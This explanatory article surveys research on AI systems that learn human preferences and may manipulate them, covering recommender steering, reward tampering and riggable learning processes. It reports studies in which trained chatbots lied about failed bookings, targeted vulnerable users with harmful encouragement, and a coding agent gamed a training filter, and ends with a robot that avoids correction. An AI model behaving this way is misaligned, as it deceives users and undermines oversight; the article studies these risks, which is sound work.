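# Learning Human Values from Frozen Evidence: Preventing Preference Manipulation and the Cost of Staleness

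## Why a system that learns what people want may change what they want

Many AI systems learn what people want from data about them. A video site estimates a viewer's tastes from past clicks. A company training a chatbot asks people which of two answers they prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to give more answers like the ones they chose. A system's evidence base is the set of records, such as clicks, ratings and comparisons, from which it infers what people want.

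A system that learns what people want may change what they want if it also acts on the people who supply its evidence. A recommender, for example, decides what its viewers see, which affects what they click on next. If some change in the viewers would raise the system's score, training can favour behaviour that causes the change, even though nobody asked for it. Preference manipulation means changing what people want, or say they want, because the change raises the system's score. One group of remedies prevents the system from influencing the evidence. The simplest is frozen evidence, which is collected only up to a fixed time so that nothing the system does later can alter it.

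### How a system learns what people want

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, whether or not it has a mind or intentions. Its policy is the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. A reward function scores outcomes or actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total score. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply.

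Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes what usually happens. The designer writes a simple reward function, the agent finds an unintended behaviour that scores well, the designer patches the function, and the cycle repeats. Researchers therefore turned to reward models, which are reward functions learned from human data.

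Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe for language models. People compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the usual assumption is that the chance of someone preferring A depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is one half. If one scores 1 point higher, the chance that the person prefers it is about 73%. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores measure only how answers compare, not how much anyone values them in absolute terms. The developer then adjusts the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly,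 with a penalty for straying far from the earlier policy, because a policy optimized strongly enough for those scores will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Comparisons are only one kind of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer which reward function would make their actions sensible.

In the recipe Liu and colleagues describe, people give their comparisons before the optimisation begins, so the new policy's replies cannot affect the data. That protection weakens when a company keeps training a system that is already acting on real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes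 a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thought the ratings, combined with other changes made at the same time, had probably amplified the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues make the general point that when an agent learns its reward function while pursuing it, the human's feedback becomes something to optimise. The agent can score better by serving the person well or by influencing whatever produces the feedback.

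A related term is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now faces. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash predictor that learned from summer data and is then used when roads are snowy. The weather causes that shift, but a recommender can cause one itself. If its measure of success is how accurately it predicts clicks, it can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might drive away the users whose clicks are hard to guess, or it might change the interests of those who stay.

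Such shifts can be welcome. A working collision warning makes drivers brake, which changes collision statistics, and Krueger and colleagues count this as a success. Nearly everything useful influences people, so influence alone is not a reason to object to a recommender.

### Changing the person, the report or the record

An agent can raise its score by changing what the person wants, by changing only what the person reports, or by tampering with the record of the report. Discussions often treat these as the same problem, but they need different fixes.

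One experiment shows both of the first two. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the failure, and through training it learned to say that the booking had gone through. This doesn't change what the user wants, but it makes the rating wrong because the user still has no ticket. The chatbot also learned to cast doubt on the trip itself, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If that works, the user no longer wants the ticket, and a good rating afterwards is sincere. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence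 that training can produce both strategies than that they would work on real customers.

In a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, called "Love". They then trained versions of the chatbot partly on that prediction. In a live test with real users, the version that gave hearts the most weight collected 28% more of them than the baseline, but scored lower on a separate reward model for helpfulness. The researchers warn that a model trained with too much weight on hearts can end its replies with repetitive lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often used the heart to close a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye invites one. The chatbot had learned to elicit hearts, but there is little reason to think that it had changed what users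 wanted.

An agent can tamper with the record of what people want without persuading anyone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. Two tiles on the grid hold the settings that decide whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points, and the agent flips a setting by standing on its tile. The best strategy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to make both settings positive and then collect both rocks and diamonds. The designer still wants diamonds, but the agent has changed the rule that was meant to express that.

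Cursor saw a milder version of this problem in a deployed product. Its engineers had been discarding training examples in which the coding agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures wouldn't count against it. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The agent had exploited a filter and had not rewritten any evidence, but the effect was similar in that the record no longer matched users' experience.

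Researchers have not settled the boundaries. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" broadly enough to include a social media algorithm that manipulates its users' emotions to get more likes. They mention this as a hypothesis about present systems. The narrower division is more useful for thinking about remedies. Better logging can catch tampering, and a better-informed user can correct a false report. Neither remedy helps much when the person's preferences have really changed, because the log and the report are then both accurate.

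*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an assistant that changes what its user wants. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, so she ends up eating badly and content. Alice would give the assistant top marks in every later survey, even though this outcome would have appalled her when she made her original request.

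### A recommender with 100 steps

Suppose a recommender serves one viewer for 100 steps, makes one recommendation per step, and is scored on the number of clicks. The viewer likes documentaries and clicks on 40% of them, so recommending only documentaries earns 40 clicks. The recommender could instead spend the first 10 steps pushing short celebrity clips, which the viewer ignores at first. Those steps earn no clicks, but they give the viewer a taste for the clips. The viewer then clicks on 80% of the clips recommended in the remaining 90 steps, for a total of 72 clicks.

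| What the recommender does | Score by the viewer's taste at each step | Score by the viewer's original taste |
|---|---|---|
| Serves documentaries throughout | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 |
| Steers for 10 steps, then serves clips | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |

On clicks alone, steering scores 32 higher over 100 steps. The recommender can learn to steer without representing the idea of persuasion. If training tries out variations over whole runs of this length and reinforces those with higher totals, it will reinforce runs that happen to include steering, and the policy will move towards them. Over T steps, steering scores 0.8 × (T − 10), compared with 0.4 × T without it, so steering scores higher only when T is above 20. An influence incentive exists whenever changing people's preferences would raise the agent's score, whether or not the agent acts on it (there is a formal test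 for this).

The result changes if, before the first step, the designer fixes a reward model of the viewer's original taste and uses it to value everything that follows. The celebrity clips are worth 0.1 a step by that taste, so steering earns 9, compared with 40 for leaving the viewer alone, and the recommender no longer has a reason to steer. The new scoring doesn't penalize manipulation itself, and the viewer is as easy to influence as before, but the acquired taste no longer counts towards the score.

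Carroll and colleagues give a starker example of the same pattern. A system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but craves once he believes them. Judged by Bob's tastes at the time, the first exposure loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Scoring every step by the unconverted Bob's tastes removes this incentive. However, this method is only as good as the initial tastes. If Bob is already a believer when the system starts, it will score highest by keeping him one, which the literature calls lock-in.

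It is fair to ask what was wrong with the 72 clicks, since the viewer did come to enjoy the clips and people acquire tastes all the time. If the system had steered the viewer toward opera instead of celebrity clips, many readers would feel differently about the steering, though the numbers would be the same. Carroll and colleagues note that retelling their own examples can likewise change our judgement of the influence without changing the mathematics. Counting clicks does not distinguish education from manipulation, and neither does a score fixed to the viewer's original taste, which penalises both.

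### Three envelopes

Fixing the target at the viewer's original taste is one way to prevent the agent from influencing the evidence. Armstrong and colleagues describe the alternatives with a thought experiment in which the designer tells the agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope. The versions of the experiment differ only in when, and under what conditions, someone writes the reward.

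Suppose someone wrote down the reward an hour ago and sealed it in an envelope. The agent can try to find out what the envelope contains, but it can't change the contents. This is past evidence, which for the recommender would be the viewer's history up to the day of launch.

If someone will instead write the reward in an hour's time, the agent can get to the envelope first and write in its own reward, presumably one that is very easy to earn. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning roughly that the agent's actions can influence which reward function it ends up with. A company collects this kind of future evidence when it retrains on next week's clicks. The recommender cannot set the viewer's taste directly, but in the worked example ten steps of celebrity clips had much the same effect.

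In the last version, the target is the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the real envelope, but doing so is pointless because what it writes carries no information about what would otherwise have been there. This is counterfactual evidence. For the recommender, it would be the taste that the viewer would have developed by next month without the recommender. An estimate of how that taste would have developed is called a natural baseline.

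All this assumes that the agent properly obeys the instruction, as Armstrong and colleagues say of the first envelope. An envelope also holds a finished reward function, whereas a viewing history is a record of behaviour that somebody has to interpret. No one can open the counterfactual envelope, so a designer has to estimate its contents, and the estimate may be poor. Past evidence is real, but it gets older every day.

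A score that follows the viewer's current taste can be rigged, but it also reflects changes the recommender didn't cause. Suppose that halfway through the 100 steps a friend persuades the viewer to prefer celebrity clips to documentaries. A score fixed to the original taste still values the clips at 0.1 a step, so the recommender keeps serving documentaries to someone who no longer wants them. Krueger and colleagues say explicitly that designers should not try to prevent preference changes that come about naturally, for example through good arguments or evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also treats preference change as natural, and is concerned only with large or rapid shifts that the system itself drives.

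The original records may also have been wrong about the person on the day they closed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a film viewer who is still finding out which films they like while the recommender collects the data. Some of the early choices are experiments, and a system that treats them as settled taste will be wrong from the start. More evidence would correct the mistake, but none can be added once the evidence base is closed.

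Counterfactual evidence can include some of this new information. The friend would have made the case anyway, so a good estimate of the viewer's life without the recommender would include the new taste. It would leave out anything the viewer came to value through the recommender, even if a recommended film changed their mind for good reasons.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that their remedy has a drawback. They conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging must settle a great deal in advance. But people go on learning and changing their minds after the designers have finished, and evidence that the agent cannot influence may not reflect those changes.

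## Influence incentives and the evidence for them

The recommender in the 100-step example had an influence incentive because steering the viewer produced 72 clicks, while serving documentaries produced only 40. The example gave every number needed to work this out. The designer of a real recommender rarely knows how far a month of celebrity clips would shift someone's taste. But designers usually know which variables can affect which others, and that is enough for a first check for an influence incentive.

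### The path test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, base the check on causal influence diagrams. A diagram of this kind has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its score and a node for each relevant fact about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe before it chooses. Their example is a system that picks posts for a user. The video recommender's diagram has the same shape, if we treat its whole 100-step policy as one decision:

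- original taste → viewing records → recommendations
- original taste → later taste
- recommendations → later taste → clicks
- recommendations → clicks

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can affect its score by way of that variable. The formal definition compares two expected scores:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the score under the best policy, X is the later taste, and X_d is the taste that some other decision d would have produced. U(X_d) is the score if the agent follows the best policy but the viewer has taste X_d. The incentive exists if U(X_d) differs from U for every optimal policy. In the example, the best policy steers the viewer and gets 72 clicks. If we keep those recommendations but give the viewer the taste that watching documentaries would have produced, the total falls to 9, so the incentive exists. If the designer instead scores every step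 by the original taste, the best policy serves documentaries and gets 40. The later taste then doesn't affect the score, so the incentive is gone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score. The diagram alone is therefore enough to rule out an incentive, without any numerical values. If no path runs from the decision to the variable, the agent cannot change the variable, and if no path runs from the variable to the score, changing it does not affect the score. They also showed how to choose numerical values for any diagram with such a path so that the incentive exists.

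The later taste lies on a path of this kind, so the recommender can have an incentive to influence it under this diagram. No arrow leads from the recommendations to the original taste, so the recommender has no incentive to influence that, even though it would score higher if the viewer had started out easier to please. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) argued for excluding variables that an agent cannot influence, because an incentive should help predict what the agent will do.

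A path shows only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, not how strong the incentive is or what direction it takes. With 15 steps instead of 100, the recommender's diagram would have the same arrows, but steering the viewer would earn 4 clicks and showing documentaries would earn 6, so the best policy would not steer. The test can also flag an agent that gains by keeping a taste unchanged, because that gain depends on the same path.

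Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to suggest a repair, in which the designer trains a separate model to predict clicks and scores the recommender on those predictions. This removes the arrow from later taste to the score. The recommender still scores well by serving posts the model predicts the viewer will click on, so it remains useful. For this to work, the model must predict what the original viewer would have clicked on. If its training data came from viewers who had already watched ten steps of celebrity clips, its predictions would reflect the acquired taste. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post by itself.

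The test is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If the company retrains the click predictor every week on fresh clicks, the diagram needs an arrow from later taste back to the score. A designer who omits it will wrongly conclude that the system lacks the incentive.

Removing the incentive to influence people also doesn't remove the influence. A recommender scored on predicted clicks may serve a documentary fan so many documentaries that the fan loses interest in everything else, even though the change doesn't raise its score. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition of a control incentive. Even if every optimal policy changed a person in the same way, there would be no control incentive unless the change affected the score. The path-specific method trains an agent to ignore whatever it could gain through chosen paths, but it doesn't prevent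 these side effects either.

### Incentives that training can hide

An agent can also have an incentive and never act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" when a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" when the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" when it does. A present incentive that the training method doesn't reveal is hidden. They are particularly concerned with the hidden incentive for auto-induced distributional shift, where a learner could improve its results by changing the data it will receive later, but behaves as if it couldn't.

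A news site's click predictor would become more accurate if its hard-to-predict readers left. If it is trained on each click separately, it can't connect today's choice of article with next month's readership, so the incentive stays hidden. Many systems are probably harmless for this reason. This protection depends on the training method, so an engineer could remove it without changing how the system is scored.

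Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out when this happens. In one, the learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero on the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next step easier. The researchers want forecasts near zero, so a learner fails if it raises its forecast to make later steps easier.

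The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the learner half a point now and loses it a full point on the next step. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the learner has given up reward now to improve the situation it will face later.

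Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the scoring rule and the short-sighted inner learner were the same as before.

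The researchers found evidence for two explanations of why learners cooperate. The first is that selection at the end of an interval favours learners whose earlier moves have made the present easier, so the outer process is far-sighted even when each learner is not. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer process that could only work in this way, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The second is that a learner cooperating now was probably cooperating just before, so cooperation tends to coincide with the better rewards in the bottom row of the table. This correlation can mislead even a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated by the end of 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers chose its starting conditions to make this possible.

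The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so if a learner invests in its future, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training. However, in one setting with ten learners and very frequent selection, the learners still cooperated (the unwanted behaviour) up to 20% of the time.

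Context swapping failed in the more realistic experiment, in which Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers used the site more often when the top article interested them more. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way shifted readers' interests more than equally accurate ones trained normally. Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts. The researchers think it was unsuitable because the copies of the site diverged, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another.

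The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so it provides little evidence of how easily real readers change. It does show that changing the training can increase the drift when the measure of success stays the same. Carroll and colleagues (2022) also found incentives to shift users' preferences in simulated recommender systems.

### Training language models on approval

Williams and colleagues ran their experiment in four settings, including the one with the booking assistant that learned to lie. In the others, users asked for support with a problem such as gambling, asked whether to try something risky, or asked political questions. The researchers used one language model to help write roughly 128,000 opening situations and another to play the users and rate the replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and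 the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Before this training, the chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost every case.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist, wanted to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to do it without anyone noticing.

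Most real users would not reward such a reply, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. When the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups, the chatbot learned to use even that arbitrary cue and targeted people who liked red. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to infer the type of user during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

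The usual safeguards did poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Another safeguard used a separate model to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the vetoing model to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often showed no change after the training, and a test that averages over all users can easily miss behaviour aimed at one in fifty.

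This is strong evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation of the ratings users report, but weaker evidence that it can change what people want. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values. The setting about risky choices comes closest to such a change. In it, a simulated user who was unsure about trying something harmful would enjoy it if they tried it, and would then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the harmful choice much more likely. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic. Their conversations also ran for only one or two turns, because training became unstable when they tried up to ten, so the experiment doesn't test the slow steering in the 100-step example.

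Later work found similar side effects when the reward came from an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users:

| Setting | Gain in approval | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
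| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These effects appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so a large increase may start from a small base. The audiences here were also simulated.

Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of the model behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, explicitly to raise engagement. In week-long trials on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after launch did better than the ones they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them.

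A company that keeps whichever version scores best in such trials is running its own outer loop, somewhat like population-based training. Any effect on users that raises engagement within the week improves a version's score, whether it comes from better conversation or from growing attachment to the chatbot. The trials measured only engagement, so their results don't show which of the two caused an increase.

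Meta's engineers did find that users' direct signals were unsafe to optimise. Thumbs-ups, like the hearts in the earlier Meta study, tended to come at the end of a conversation, and people seldom gave one to a clarifying question. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers above useful questions. Version 12 was optimised too far. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user traffic, well above the usual range, yet use of the chatbots fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had exploited errors in the reward model and had not influenced anyone in the intended direction. Nie and colleagues now use the user signals only to help choose training examples.

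OpenAI drew a different lesson from its own trouble with flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the update it withdrew in 2025, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that users enjoy at first but later regret. But in the recommender example, steering users earns a higher total only when the system adds up its score over more than 20 steps. Optimizing for long-term satisfaction can therefore strengthen the incentive to change what satisfies people, unless the designer also fixes whose satisfaction counts.

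### Assistants that remember their users

An assistant with a memory adds to its own evidence as it works. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave their histories to several models before asking the models for personal advice. They measured agreement by how often the models avoided telling people they were in the wrong. When the models had a memory profile, a short summary of what the system had learned about the user, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some of the effect does not depend on information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after an artificial conversation that involved no real user.

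Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied agents that choose what to save in their notes. In one conversation, a user made a questionable claim, such as that throwing belongings away is never right. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked neutral questions in a new one. Across 16 models, the later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. In one case, the agent noted that the user preferred a keep-everything method. The user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client and did not mention the method, but the agent still recommended using it to catalogue every item.

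The agents chose which claims to save, so part of that gap may reflect claims they would have accepted anyway. But the notes do seem to matter, because when the researchers firmly told one model not to save such claims, its failures fell to the level of runs with no saved note. Newer models also failed much less often. Under one of the two agent frameworks, the failure rate fell from 71% for GPT-5.5 to 15% for GPT-6-Sol.

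The wording of the notes is a bigger worry for the trustworthiness of the evidence than the agreement is. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, so a passing opinion might become a settled preference. The assistant's earlier behavior can also affect its later answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested a memory system called Zep on moral questions after conversations in which the user had held a mistaken view. The sycophancy rate was 24.8% when the assistant had supported that view and 15.7% when it had argued against it.

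Nobody trained these assistants to manipulate their records, and the experiments offered them no reward for doing so. The distortion is accidental in the sense used above. But if a company later trained on these notes as evidence of what users want, it would be learning partly from what the assistants had written.

### Whether AI can change people's minds

An incentive to influence users matters in practice only if AI can influence real people. Simulations can't test this, because their programmers decide how simulated users change their minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises three human studies that suggest AI does have this influence. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a policy issue, and their own views on it shifted measurably.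 Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when it was given basic demographic facts about the person it was addressing. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 20% on average after they discussed it briefly with an AI, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

The last result matters most for a system that keeps learning from its users. A company that retrains every month would collect evidence from people whose beliefs its system had already changed.

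All three studies show that a system can change people's opinions. But the researchers chose the direction of the change, and no system learned through training that changing opinions would raise its score. To show that training had led a deployed system to manipulate its users, researchers would have to measure what users wanted before and after using it, compare them with users of a differently trained version, and trace the difference to the reward. Meta's trials had real users, a comparison group and a system trained for engagement, but they did not measure what the users wanted.

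## When an agent can steer what it learns

In the envelope thought experiment, the agent either reads a reward that someone else chose or writes its own. Most real learning falls between the two. A recommender that asks viewers about their tastes can learn something true from the answers, but the way it asks can also change the answers. Armstrong and colleagues defined two properties that distinguish learning from steering, and proved what can happen when a learning process lacks them.

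### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

In the model, an agent takes n actions and makes an observation after each one. The complete sequence of actions and observations is its history, h_n. The environment, μ, determines how likely each observation is. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability. A reward function, R, gives every complete history a score.

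A learning process, ρ, assigns a probability to each reward function once the history is complete:

P(R | h_n, ρ)

This definition includes bad processes. For example, "use whatever the envelope contains" is a learning process even if the agent can write in the envelope.

Since a reward function is just a list of scores, we can average two of them by giving each history the mean of its two scores. Let e_ρ(h_n) be the average of all the reward functions after history h_n, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h_m, the sum over complete histories

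Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. The agent's choices may affect how much it learns, but they cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Ordinary evidence works like this. Looking at a tossed coin will make you certain of heads or tails, but you can't make heads more likely by deciding to look.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires a fixed rule, η, that assigns probabilities to reward functions using only the environment, so that the agent's history matters only as a clue to which environment it is in:

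P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ), summed over environments μ

The agent can investigate μ thoroughly or barely at all, but it can't change the reward function that goes with μ.

### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts a reward function based on the answer. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts R_B, which gives a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts R_D, which gives only 1 because medicine is harder. There are four possible environments, labelled by the mother's answer and then the father's: BB, BD, DB and DD.

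The learning rule is the same in every case below. Only the child's prior beliefs about the parents differ.

| What the child believes beforehand | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree (BB or DD, equally likely) | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently (all four equally likely) | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
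| The mother will say banker and the father doctor (BD for certain) | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right. The rule η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD, and asking either parent reveals which environment the child is in.

If the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of each answer whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. To see that it is influenceable, suppose that some rule η fixed the probability of R_B in the environment BD at q. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" could be in BB or BD, with equal probability, but is certain of R_B. The average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so q must be 1. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" could be in BD or DD and is certain of R_D, so q must be 0. Since q cannot be both, no such rule exists. The right career in BD depends on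 which parent the child asks.

If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking teaches it nothing. The child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask the mother because banking pays more. A designer therefore can't tell from the learning rule alone whether a process is riggable, because that also depends on what the agent knows about the people it asks.

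### Swapping goals and accepting certain losses

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a fair coin decides its side. On heads, it plays white and its goal is for white to win. On tails, it plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two goals without changing the sides, so that if it plays white, its goal will be for black to win.

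Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But in chess against an equal opponent, the agent might succeed about half the time if it tries to win and nearly always if it tries to lose, so it swaps the goals. The definition doesn't rule this out because it covers only each goal's overall probability, and the swap changes which goal goes with which side.

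Riggable processes allow something stranger. Return to the child who knows what each parent will say, and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1 point under either reward function:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score if banking is right (R_B) | 9 | 10 |
| Score if medicine is right (R_D) | 0 | 1 |

If the child asks the mother, it will adopt R_B and score 9, and if it asks the father, it will adopt R_D and score 1. An agent that maximises its score under whichever reward function it ends up with will ask the mother, even though asking the father is 1 point better under both R_B and R_D.

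### What the theorems show

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the reward function depends on a fixed fact, new evidence can change the agent's estimate of that function, but the expected change is zero. The expected estimate therefore depends only on the agent's current beliefs about the environment, not on its policy π.

Armstrong and colleagues also proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of the kind the child accepts. If its best policy were certain to do worse than some alternative, then for each reward function we could pick a threshold that the alternative always scores above and the best policy always scores below. The reward functions are the same on average under both policies, so the average threshold is too. The alternative's expected score would then be above that average and the best policy's would be below it, which contradicts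 the assumption that the policy is best.

The next theorem shows that a process is riggable if and only if we can relabel its reward functions so that the agent accepts a guaranteed loss. Relabelling replaces the reward functions but does not change how the process selects among them. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead, on average, to different reward functions. We can relabel these so that the first reward function scores the two actions 1 and 2, and the second scores them −1 and 0. The second action is then better by 1 under both reward functions. But the agent gets 1 if it takes the first action and adopts the first reward function, and 0 if it takes the second action and adopts the second. It therefore takes the first action. A riggable process may do no damage with its current reward functions, but the way it learns does not guarantee this.

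As a partial converse, every unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of environments. For the parents who answer independently, one suitable rule assigns 2R_B to BB, 2R_D to DD and zero reward to BD and DB. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of 2R_B and zero is R_B, as required. The other answers work the same way.

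Despite this equivalence, an agent that is learning about facts in this technical sense may not be learning about the facts the designer had in mind. Nobody would choose a rule under which neither career matters if the parents disagree. The construction can also require impossible environments. If both parents write down their answers in advance and the child sees both after choosing whom to ask, it requires twelve extra environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. And because the rewritten process has the same average rewards, it leads to the same behaviour, so the chess player would still swap its goals.

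### The dispute over Bayesian learners

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that learning values differs from learning ordinary facts because the agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones. An example from the website Arbital shows the difficulty and a natural solution. A delivery robot assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting a package at home and 40% to the user wanting it at the office. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The user will correct the robot if they see it going the wrong way.

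A naive robot adopts the most likely goal, home delivery, and maximises its score on that goal. It is certain to score 1 if it avoids the user. If the user sees it, its expected score is only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office. The robot would therefore accept a detour that lowered its score by up to 0.4 to avoid being corrected.

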